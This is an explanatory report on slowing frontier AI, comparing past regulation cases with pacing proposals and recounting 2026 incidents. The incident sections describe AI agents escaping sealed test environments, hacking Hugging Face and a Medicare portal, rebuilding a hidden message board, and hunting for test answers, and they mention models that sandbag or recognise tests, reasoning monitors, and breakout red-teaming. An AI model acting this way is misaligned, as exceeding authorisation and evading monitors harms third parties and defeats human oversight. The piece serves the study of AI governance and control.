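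The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their CFC use, which would not have saved the ozone layer, but it included a procedure for going further. The parties can tighten limits on substances the protocol already covers by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the new limits bind every party without further ratification. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time, as well as money from a common fund. Adding a new substance requires an amendment that each country must ratify, as with the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals replaced CFCs and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

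Substitutes made all this easier, and the prospect of regulation encouraged their development. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had dropped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and the treaty created one. When people cite the lack of a substitute as a reason not to regulate, that lack may therefore be a result of the absence of regulation.

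The Montreal Protocol is rightly famous, but it did not come in time to prevent serious damage. Scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until around 2066. If the chemistry had been somewhat more destructive, the same diplomacy might have come too late.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors discovered in 1921 that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stops petrol engines from knocking. A US Public Health Service scientist warned in October 1922 that the additive could be a serious menace to public health, but the fuel went on sale the next year. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in May 1925 its maker, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a public conference.

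The physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly warned the conference that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in almost universal use before anyone noticed. Industry representatives replied that nobody had shown any harm to the public and that the country needed the fuel. The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of experts, which examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others over about seven months. In January 1926 it reported finding no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

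The committee knew its study was short, warned that wider use might produce different results, and recommended that the government keep investigating. The government largely left the research to the industry and its chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, who maintained that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the fuel. For about forty years, companies with an interest in the answer funded most of the research. Kehoe also treated the lead he found in people's bodies as natural. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that most of it came from industry.

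The first binding national rules on leaded petrol in the United States came in 1973, 51 years after the first warning. Health was one reason, but carmakers were also about to meet new pollution limits by fitting catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so drivers needed unleaded fuel anyway. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because manufacturers also removed lead from food cans. The government banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

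A quick decision may still take years to carry out. When a British royal commission recommended unleaded petrol in April 1983, the environment secretary accepted the advice within half an hour. General sales of leaded petrol in Britain ended in 2000, after most of the older cars that needed it had gone. Algeria, the last country to sell it at filling stations, stopped in 2021.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

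Each interval in the table starts at the first public or official warning. The table includes both national and international rules because they took very different lengths of time.

| Case | First warning | First binding national rule | First binding international rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | June 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 (14 months) | Test ban, October 1963 (18 years) | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force 1970 |
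| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 (23 months, funded research only) | None for laboratory work | Revised and relaxed from January 1979 |
| CFCs and ozone | June 1974 | US ban on most spray cans, 1978 (4 years) | Montreal Protocol, January 1989 (14.5 years) | Phase-out in rich countries by 1996 |
| Leaded petrol | October 1922 | US rules, 1973 (51 years) | None worldwide | Last country stopped in 2021 |

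In three of the cases, the United States had some binding rule within about four years, while international rules took more than fourteen years. One government can act fairly quickly if it wants to. For AI, much therefore depends on which problems one country can handle alone. A US rule could cover most of today's leading AI companies, but it could not stop a rival state from training its own models.

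The number of actors matters less than who has power over them. If numbers mattered most, leaded petrol should have been easy to control, since one company made the additive in the United States. Nuclear weapons also involved very few actors at first, but they were rival states. Genetic research was spread over many laboratories, yet the rules came quickly because most of those laboratories depended on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). There are few frontier AI companies, but they raise their money from investors and customers, so no public body has the leverage over them that NIH had over the laboratories. A government could still gain some leverage, for example by making safety tests a condition of its contracts.

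Rules also came sooner where outsiders could check compliance. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only the explosions that other countries could detect. The biological weapons treaty that reassured the participants at Asilomar had no provision for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it. AI is only partly open to such checks. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a uranium plant, but an inspector looking at the building cannot tell what model the company is training, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without leaving a trace.

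Scientists and companies had less to lose from restrictions where a safer alternative existed. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, and chemical companies could sell CFC substitutes at a profit. Nobody offered the Soviet Union an acceptable substitute for the bomb. An AI company can replace a risky model with a safer one for most commercial purposes. But if it believes that the first to build a much more capable system will gain a lasting advantage, its position is closer to that of the nuclear powers.

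The best-designed rules were those that people could change. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but they became strict within five years because governments had agreed beforehand how to tighten them. NIH had no such procedure, so it took 30 months to loosen initial limits that were too strict. This supports incremental governance if the first law includes a fast way to change it. Usually, each correction has to go back through the legislature, which is much closer to what happened at NIH.

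A pause can also give slow rule-making time to finish. NIH took 23 months to write its recombinant DNA guidelines, long enough for nearly six doublings at AI's recent rate. The delay was tolerable largely because researchers had stopped the riskiest experiments before deliberations began. By contrast, manufacturers kept making CFCs while diplomats negotiated, and drivers used leaded petrol for half a century while scientists argued about it.

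### The limits of four cases

People remember these four cases because the danger was real or the response was notable, while most warnings that came to nothing have been forgotten. The cases therefore can't show how long governments usually take to respond, or how often early warnings turn out to be right. The starting dates are also matters of judgement. If Pollack's worry in 1971 counts as the first warning about recombinant DNA, the response took five years rather than two.

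No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there were false alarms that might have started a nuclear war, and the good outcome may owe something to luck. Even if the chance of a nuclear war since then had been one in two, the world could have avoided one by luck, and people could now be crediting arms control.

None of these technologies improved itself, either. Bombs became about 700 times more powerful between 1945 and 1952, but people designed them. Genetic engineering advanced quickly between 1976 and 1979, but researchers planned the experiments and needed NIH's money throughout. If AI capability keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in 30 months, the length of time the NIH guidelines went unchanged. Recursive self-improvement could make that growth faster, and none of the four histories shows how an institution would cope with it.

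## Ways to slow frontier AI development

In 1974 biologists put off their riskiest experiments, and the delay gave NIH time to write its guidelines. In July 2026 employees of AI companies asked for the means to do something similar. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared about a week after OpenAI discovered that its agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to do it together.

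Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it commits them to so little that both someone who wants a slowdown next month and someone who expects never to need one could sign it.

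Supporters of pacing might disagree about what it includes. The AI Futures Project uses the word for any control over when companies in a country develop AI above some level of capability, including a temporary stop. Amodei says it means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training. A company can therefore support pacing and still oppose its strongest forms.

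### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for wanting to slow AI development. First, he thought progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack made him fear that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, equally indifferent to its instructions, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

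Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. A company that only delayed training its next model would therefore gain little safety.

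Amodei's plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access close to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where laws hinder this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that "passing laws can take time". He therefore wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime.

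By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for it. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. The government could block the release of a model that failed outside tests, as in his June proposal, and could also stop the model's training or internal use. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

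Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* fully describes the remaining principles, which would slow development directly. Under a "speed limit", a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones, except in safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait. To pace development more broadly, the agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to capping computing power, but he names no thresholds, so nobody can tell how much the law would slow companies down.

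Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier". The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, about a third of the recent doubling time.

### A temporary stop

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes in more detail how a government could enforce a slower pace. The project's researchers wrote it in about a week and call the ideas tentative. They offer four options and would start with the simplest, a temporary stop, and move to harder ones as officials gained experience.

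The US government could enforce a stop to frontier AI development by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Any chip not doing that would have to sit idle, so nobody could train a new frontier model. Auditors would only have to check what the chips were doing. Some researchers think the government could impose this rule today with almost no preparation.

A company could weaken the rule by generating training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. Progress would slow most at the start of the stop, but companies might catch up quickly when it ended. The researchers also worry that if an international agreement collapsed, a large stock of unused chips could make progress very fast. They therefore treat a domestic stop as a way to gain time to set up something more durable.

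### Quotas for computing power

Under a quota, companies could keep developing models, but with far fewer chips. In the AI Futures example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for building better models. The company would still earn money from its existing models, which makes a quota easier to accept than a complete stop.

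Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the shares, and whistleblowers could report cheating. The obvious way to cheat is to have a friendly outside firm generate training data as a "customer" and send it back. A company could also train on records of what its real customers did. The researchers would make companies promise to do neither.

Safety research is harder to police because much of it also helps companies build more capable models. A technique for finding a model's errors, for example, may help engineers make it smarter. The researchers propose requiring companies to publish this work, so that a company that used its safety quota to improve its models would pay for the work alone but share the results with every competitor. However, companies would then be reluctant to use their best secret methods in that work, so the published research might concern systems unlike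 the ones that matter most. The researchers suggest starting the quota at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

Officials would also measure capability, perhaps with the Epoch index, and tighten the quotas if progress was still too fast. A company might then make its models do badly on the tests. The researchers think auditors could detect this by training the model on the tested skills and seeing what it could really do. That may be optimistic, since evaluators already struggle with models that recognise when they are being tested.

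In the researchers' modelling, a fixed quota gains most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low. They would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI models are more useful for safety research. A fixed percentage also allows more research as companies buy more chips. If a company's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, its 5% quota would equal all the computing power it owns today after a little over three years.

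### A minimum age for models used in AI research

The researchers' alternative to quotas is a rule that people may use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago. Companies could still train and sell newer models. Amodei's speed limit works the same way but with a shorter wait.

Suppose models' time horizons double every *T* months and the rule lets companies' researchers use only models at least *A* months old. If companies finish new models continually, the best model their researchers may use has a time horizon 2^(−*A*/*T*) times that of the newest model.

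| Minimum age | Share of the newest model's horizon if *T* is 4 months | Share if *T* is 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 92% | 85% |
| 60 days | 71% | 50% |
| 90 days | 60% | 36% |
| 9 months | 21% | 4% |

Anthropic's 14 days hardly matter by this measure, while nine months would make a large difference. The comparison is rough because a model with half the horizon is not necessarily half as useful to a researcher. If the rule worked, it would also lengthen *T*, which would raise the percentages.

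An age rule is attractive because, as the table shows, it restricts research most when AI is improving fastest. If recursive self-improvement turns out to be weak, the rule will restrict research only a little, so people who doubt that it will happen have less reason to object. The public would also get each model months before the company could use it to build the next one, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. The rule would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

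Auditors could easily record a model's age, but they would have to decide which uses count as AI research. A programmer who asks a new model to fix a billing system may be improving tools that the research team also uses. If the law exempted safety research, as Amodei's proposal does, companies would have a reason to describe capability research as safety work. AI Futures would drop the exemption if it proved too easy to abuse. Regulators would also need a rule for models that a company updates continually, since these never clearly finish training.

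### A ceiling on assessed risk

Computing power and model age are proxies for danger, which the AI Futures researchers would ideally limit directly. Several outside groups would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of the estimates to stay below a ceiling. A company could comply by slowing down, using a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. If the estimates were accurate, the ceiling would slow progress most when the danger was greatest.

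The example ceiling is a 1% risk of catastrophe per month for each company, which the researchers admit is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The researchers chose the number because they doubt that the United States could do much better alone while staying ahead of China, which is more an argument for international agreement than for the ceiling.

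Nobody yet knows how to make such estimates reliably, and METR's existing assessments do not put a number on the danger. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could press for high ones to punish a company it disliked. It would be hard to prove that an assessor was biased. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work at AI Futures themselves, raise a related objection to Amodei's plan in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They argue that regulators cannot reliably judge a future model's dangers, so case-by-case approval may simply let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

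Quotas and age rules are cruder than a risk ceiling, but officials can check whether a company has broken them. Until risk assessment improves, an age rule looks like the better choice for the danger of recursive self-improvement.

### Slowing only automated research

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, favours slowing progress towards fully automated AI research, which Fist and Khan call "pacing" in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They do not want to slow AI as a whole, because it could bring new medicines and abundant robotic labour. They think that, with good preparation, AI could even improve and spread faster than it does now while governments manage the risks of automating its development.

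Fist and Khan are unsure whether that automation is close, so they recommend "low-regret" preparations that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Their position is close to Narayanan's, since he also considers full recursive self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power. Regulating only full recursive self-improvement would leave hospitals and ordinary software firms alone, but it would not cover a model that people built in the usual way, even if that model could already help someone make a biological weapon.

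### Embedded evaluators

All these rules depend on someone who can see inside the company. An outsider who receives a finished model for testing cannot tell how many chips the company used to train it or which model helped design it. Embedded evaluators would work at the company and see this as it happened. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material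 and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified.

No other evaluator had that level of access when Anthropic announced the arrangement. Some outside groups get less information but can publish freely, while others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that his company would also admit evaluators with employee-like access.

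In his commentary on the November essay, Mowshowitz calls these commitments excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic had already shown how much information such protection can keep from readers. However, the 11-week investigation must have begun before the October announcement, so it is not a clean test of the new terms.

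There are also very few evaluators. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Based on the LinkedIn figures from July, there is one evaluator for roughly every 930 Anthropic employees. Krell would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models improve.

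Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that they come from the same small AI safety movement as the company's founders. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but it does not address shared friends and assumptions. Government examiners would help, and Amodei's law would allow them. For now, the evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a training run.

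### Who gains from a slowdown

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for its latest Gemini model's gains only a day before he published his essay. Amodei hopes good practices will spread by example, since companies compete for the same recruits. That may work for cheap measures such as publishing a safety report, but a long delay is expensive, so he now wants a law that binds every frontier company.

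A law would also reduce antitrust risk, because companies would not have to agree on a waiting period if Congress set one. US antitrust law forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private pact to delay new products could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The risk is greater for OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, which, according to Diario TI, relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

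Some opponents think the companies want such rules because they would profit from them. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), says companies that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Hot Air points to draft legislation from Anthropic that set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, about a hundredth of Hot Air's figure for today's largest models. A threshold that low could burden many smaller companies, but legislators could set a higher one, as California and New York did.

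Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, suspects Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. He agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says in Common Dreams that the only federal bill the company has backed would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Hot Air and Bullock could both be right if Anthropic wants rules that restrict it only weakly but hinder others. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which is a fair test. The company's motives matter less for an age rule that applies to every frontier company and can be checked by outsiders.

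### The lives that delay might cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, as Amodei believes, slowing it down would let some people die who might have lived.

A crude calculation unrealistically assumes that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so a year's delay would lose 62 million lives, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The real death toll from delay would be much lower, because new drugs need trials and doctors could keep using existing models. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible, or that a delay would not reduce it, can still reasonably object.

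### Washington and Beijing

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported days later that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He signed an accord with six companies that promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, which may help supporters of regulation, but Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. The AI Futures researchers think state governments, or the companies acting together, might be able to enforce some of their proposals instead.

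China's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. According to Hot Air, the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" would only get in the way of governing AI internationally. The response is not surprising, since Amodei had asked for cooperation with China while supporting export controls against it. But it does not show that Beijing is indifferent to the danger. China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and China and the United States have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

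If China does not slow down, US companies could lose their lead. AI Futures Project researchers put that lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Slowing the United States would slow China too. It would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft, which would end the lead at once. US companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

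This is a good reply to the claim that any slowdown hands victory to China, but it limits what one country can achieve. A year is about as long as California took to bring a proposed AI law into force, and the EU needed more than four years for its duties on general-purpose models. The lead may also be smaller than estimated. Hot Air reports that a Chinese model released in November scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. The researchers think an agreement that included China could gain years, perhaps decades, though each side would need ways to check how the other was using its chips.

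### The case for a full stop

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says in Common Dreams that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, and permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The pause is fairly clear, but the permanent ban would need a test for whether a model exceeded those abilities. The bill also would not bind China.

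Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the most thorough case for stopping in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing goals into it, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can produce goals that only resemble the intended ones. They expect that a system far more intelligent than people would pursue its own goals and prevent anyone from correcting it, and that nobody would survive to learn from the failure. On this view, an extra year or two of the same kind of research would only postpone the disaster.

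Soares applied the argument to the employees' letter, which he thought decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, he asked what use security measures and oversight would be against a superintelligence that improves itself. He also said experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed that way about its safety. Even the low end of his range would justify closing a bridge. But nobody has the authority to stop every country that can train a frontier model, as a city can close its own bridge.

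MIRI researchers tried to design such an authority in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of Hot Air's figure for today's largest models. Members would track AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, into monitored sites. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

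The limits are low because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Low limits are also hard to enforce, since 16 such chips fit into two servers, which are far harder to spot than a uranium plant. The MIRI researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement like this, and that technical advances could make it less effective.

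The case for slowing development depends mostly on whether present methods can produce a safe superintelligence. Amodei believes they can and says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods cannot, but nobody can test their argument on systems that do not exist. Stopping would be the cautious choice if everyone did it, because people could restart development but could not undo the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

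A full stop would give slow institutions as much time as they needed, but they would have to agree on it while development continued. Formal talks on the nuclear test ban took five years, long enough for 15 doublings at AI's recent rate. The United States and China would probably have to halt the largest training runs first and negotiate the treaty afterwards, much as the biologists suspended their experiments before they settled the rules.

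## How companies and governments reacted to the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. No law required either company to stop work, but both stopped some of it. The dates give a rough measure of how quickly companies and governments respond to a real warning.

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Outsiders told | Company acted | Government acted |
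|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs in late May, alert on 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Began stopping tests on 19 July, later paused some training for two weeks | Senate inquiry in September |
| OpenAI agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Had been tightening controls since July | Hearing on 6 October |
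| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Paused some tests and training for several weeks | FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | Same day | By 25 September | Paused from 20 September to 1 October | Voluntary accord on 29 September |

The last column makes governments look more responsive than they were. Axios reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The accord, which President Trump signed with six companies, was not a response to any one incident.

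### The attack on Hugging Face

During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to solve exercises on sealed-off computers, but some got onto the internet and looked for the answers. METR, which investigated with another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

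No person had told the agents to attack anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of their behaviour to exercises that may have been impossible. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so days of hacking gained them nothing. In another post that July, OpenAI wrote that its earlier models stopped when they hit such limits, while a newer one often kept trying.

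OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. Their repairs, finished on 8 July, happened to wipe the message board, and agents built a new one the same day. The attack on Hugging Face started three days later and ended before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

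Very little of those eight weeks was spent deliberating. The warning existed but did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, about nine days earlier than they were actually alerted. That estimate benefits from hindsight because, while investigating the attack, OpenAI improved the software's ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

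OpenAI used weaker safeguards in its own tests than in the product it gave customers. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. A law that applied only when a company released a model would therefore have missed the attack. This supports Amodei's proposal to regulate internal use as well.

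### Incidents that came to light late

On 18 June, some of OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government portal that provides data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in. A hearing followed on 6 October.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim had already gone public, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day after tracing the attack. OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, which had no public report to alert it. The range depends on when in August the company found out. OpenAI may have needed the time to check old records. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the suspicion that companies disclose faster when someone else already knows.

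Breaches by Anthropic's models also took months to become public. The Anadolu Agency reported that three of the models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed these breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and disclosed a fourth incident in September.

There were many more incidents than the table lists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Associated Press reported in September that the company's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

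California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines these mainly as incidents that kill or injure someone or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack meets that definition, and a break-in at a data portal probably doesn't. So for most of these incidents, the companies largely decided for themselves when to disclose them and how much to say.

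### What the companies stopped

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

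The attack was one of the reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was rewriting those rules by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

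Before restarting work, OpenAI isolated its test computers more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

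Stopping agents within an hour of a warning signal would be a large improvement on July, when OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack began. The agents took about a day to go from their first commands on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters, so a one-hour response could interrupt a similar attack if the monitor detects it early.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, the company made the decision itself.

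OpenAI's new defences failed on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run resumed, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI reacted the same day and stopped more of its work, pausing training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

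During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. The company fixed what they found and cut its research environments off from the internet. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

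One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Months later, systems around the world were still running the faulty one. Legislators can likewise settle on the right measure long before it takes effect.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* made the restart public on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several new vulnerabilities found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI itself had decided when to stop, what to repair and when it was safe to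 restart.

The two pauses in OpenAI's training lasted 25 days altogether, about a fifth of a four-month doubling time. If all progress had stopped on those days, capability would have ended up about 13% lower than without the pauses. The real effect was probably smaller because other research continued, although the delay to the largest run may have added to it. Engineers had time to repair their defences during the pauses, but 25 days was almost no time for legislators to act.

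### The shelved model

On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. After the summer's attacks, that was an obvious reason to hold it back, but OpenAI still gave up a product it had been about to sell.

OpenAI's competitors continued to launch models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, though it restricted access at first. The Chinese model that nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on one index followed in November. Altman later said slowing down had been a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

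These releases show what a company risks by holding a model back alone. They do not show that any competitor ignored a danger OpenAI had found, since the fault might have been limited to one model. Shelving a release also does not by itself deal with a model that exceeds its permissions, because the company can keep using it internally.

### How governments answered

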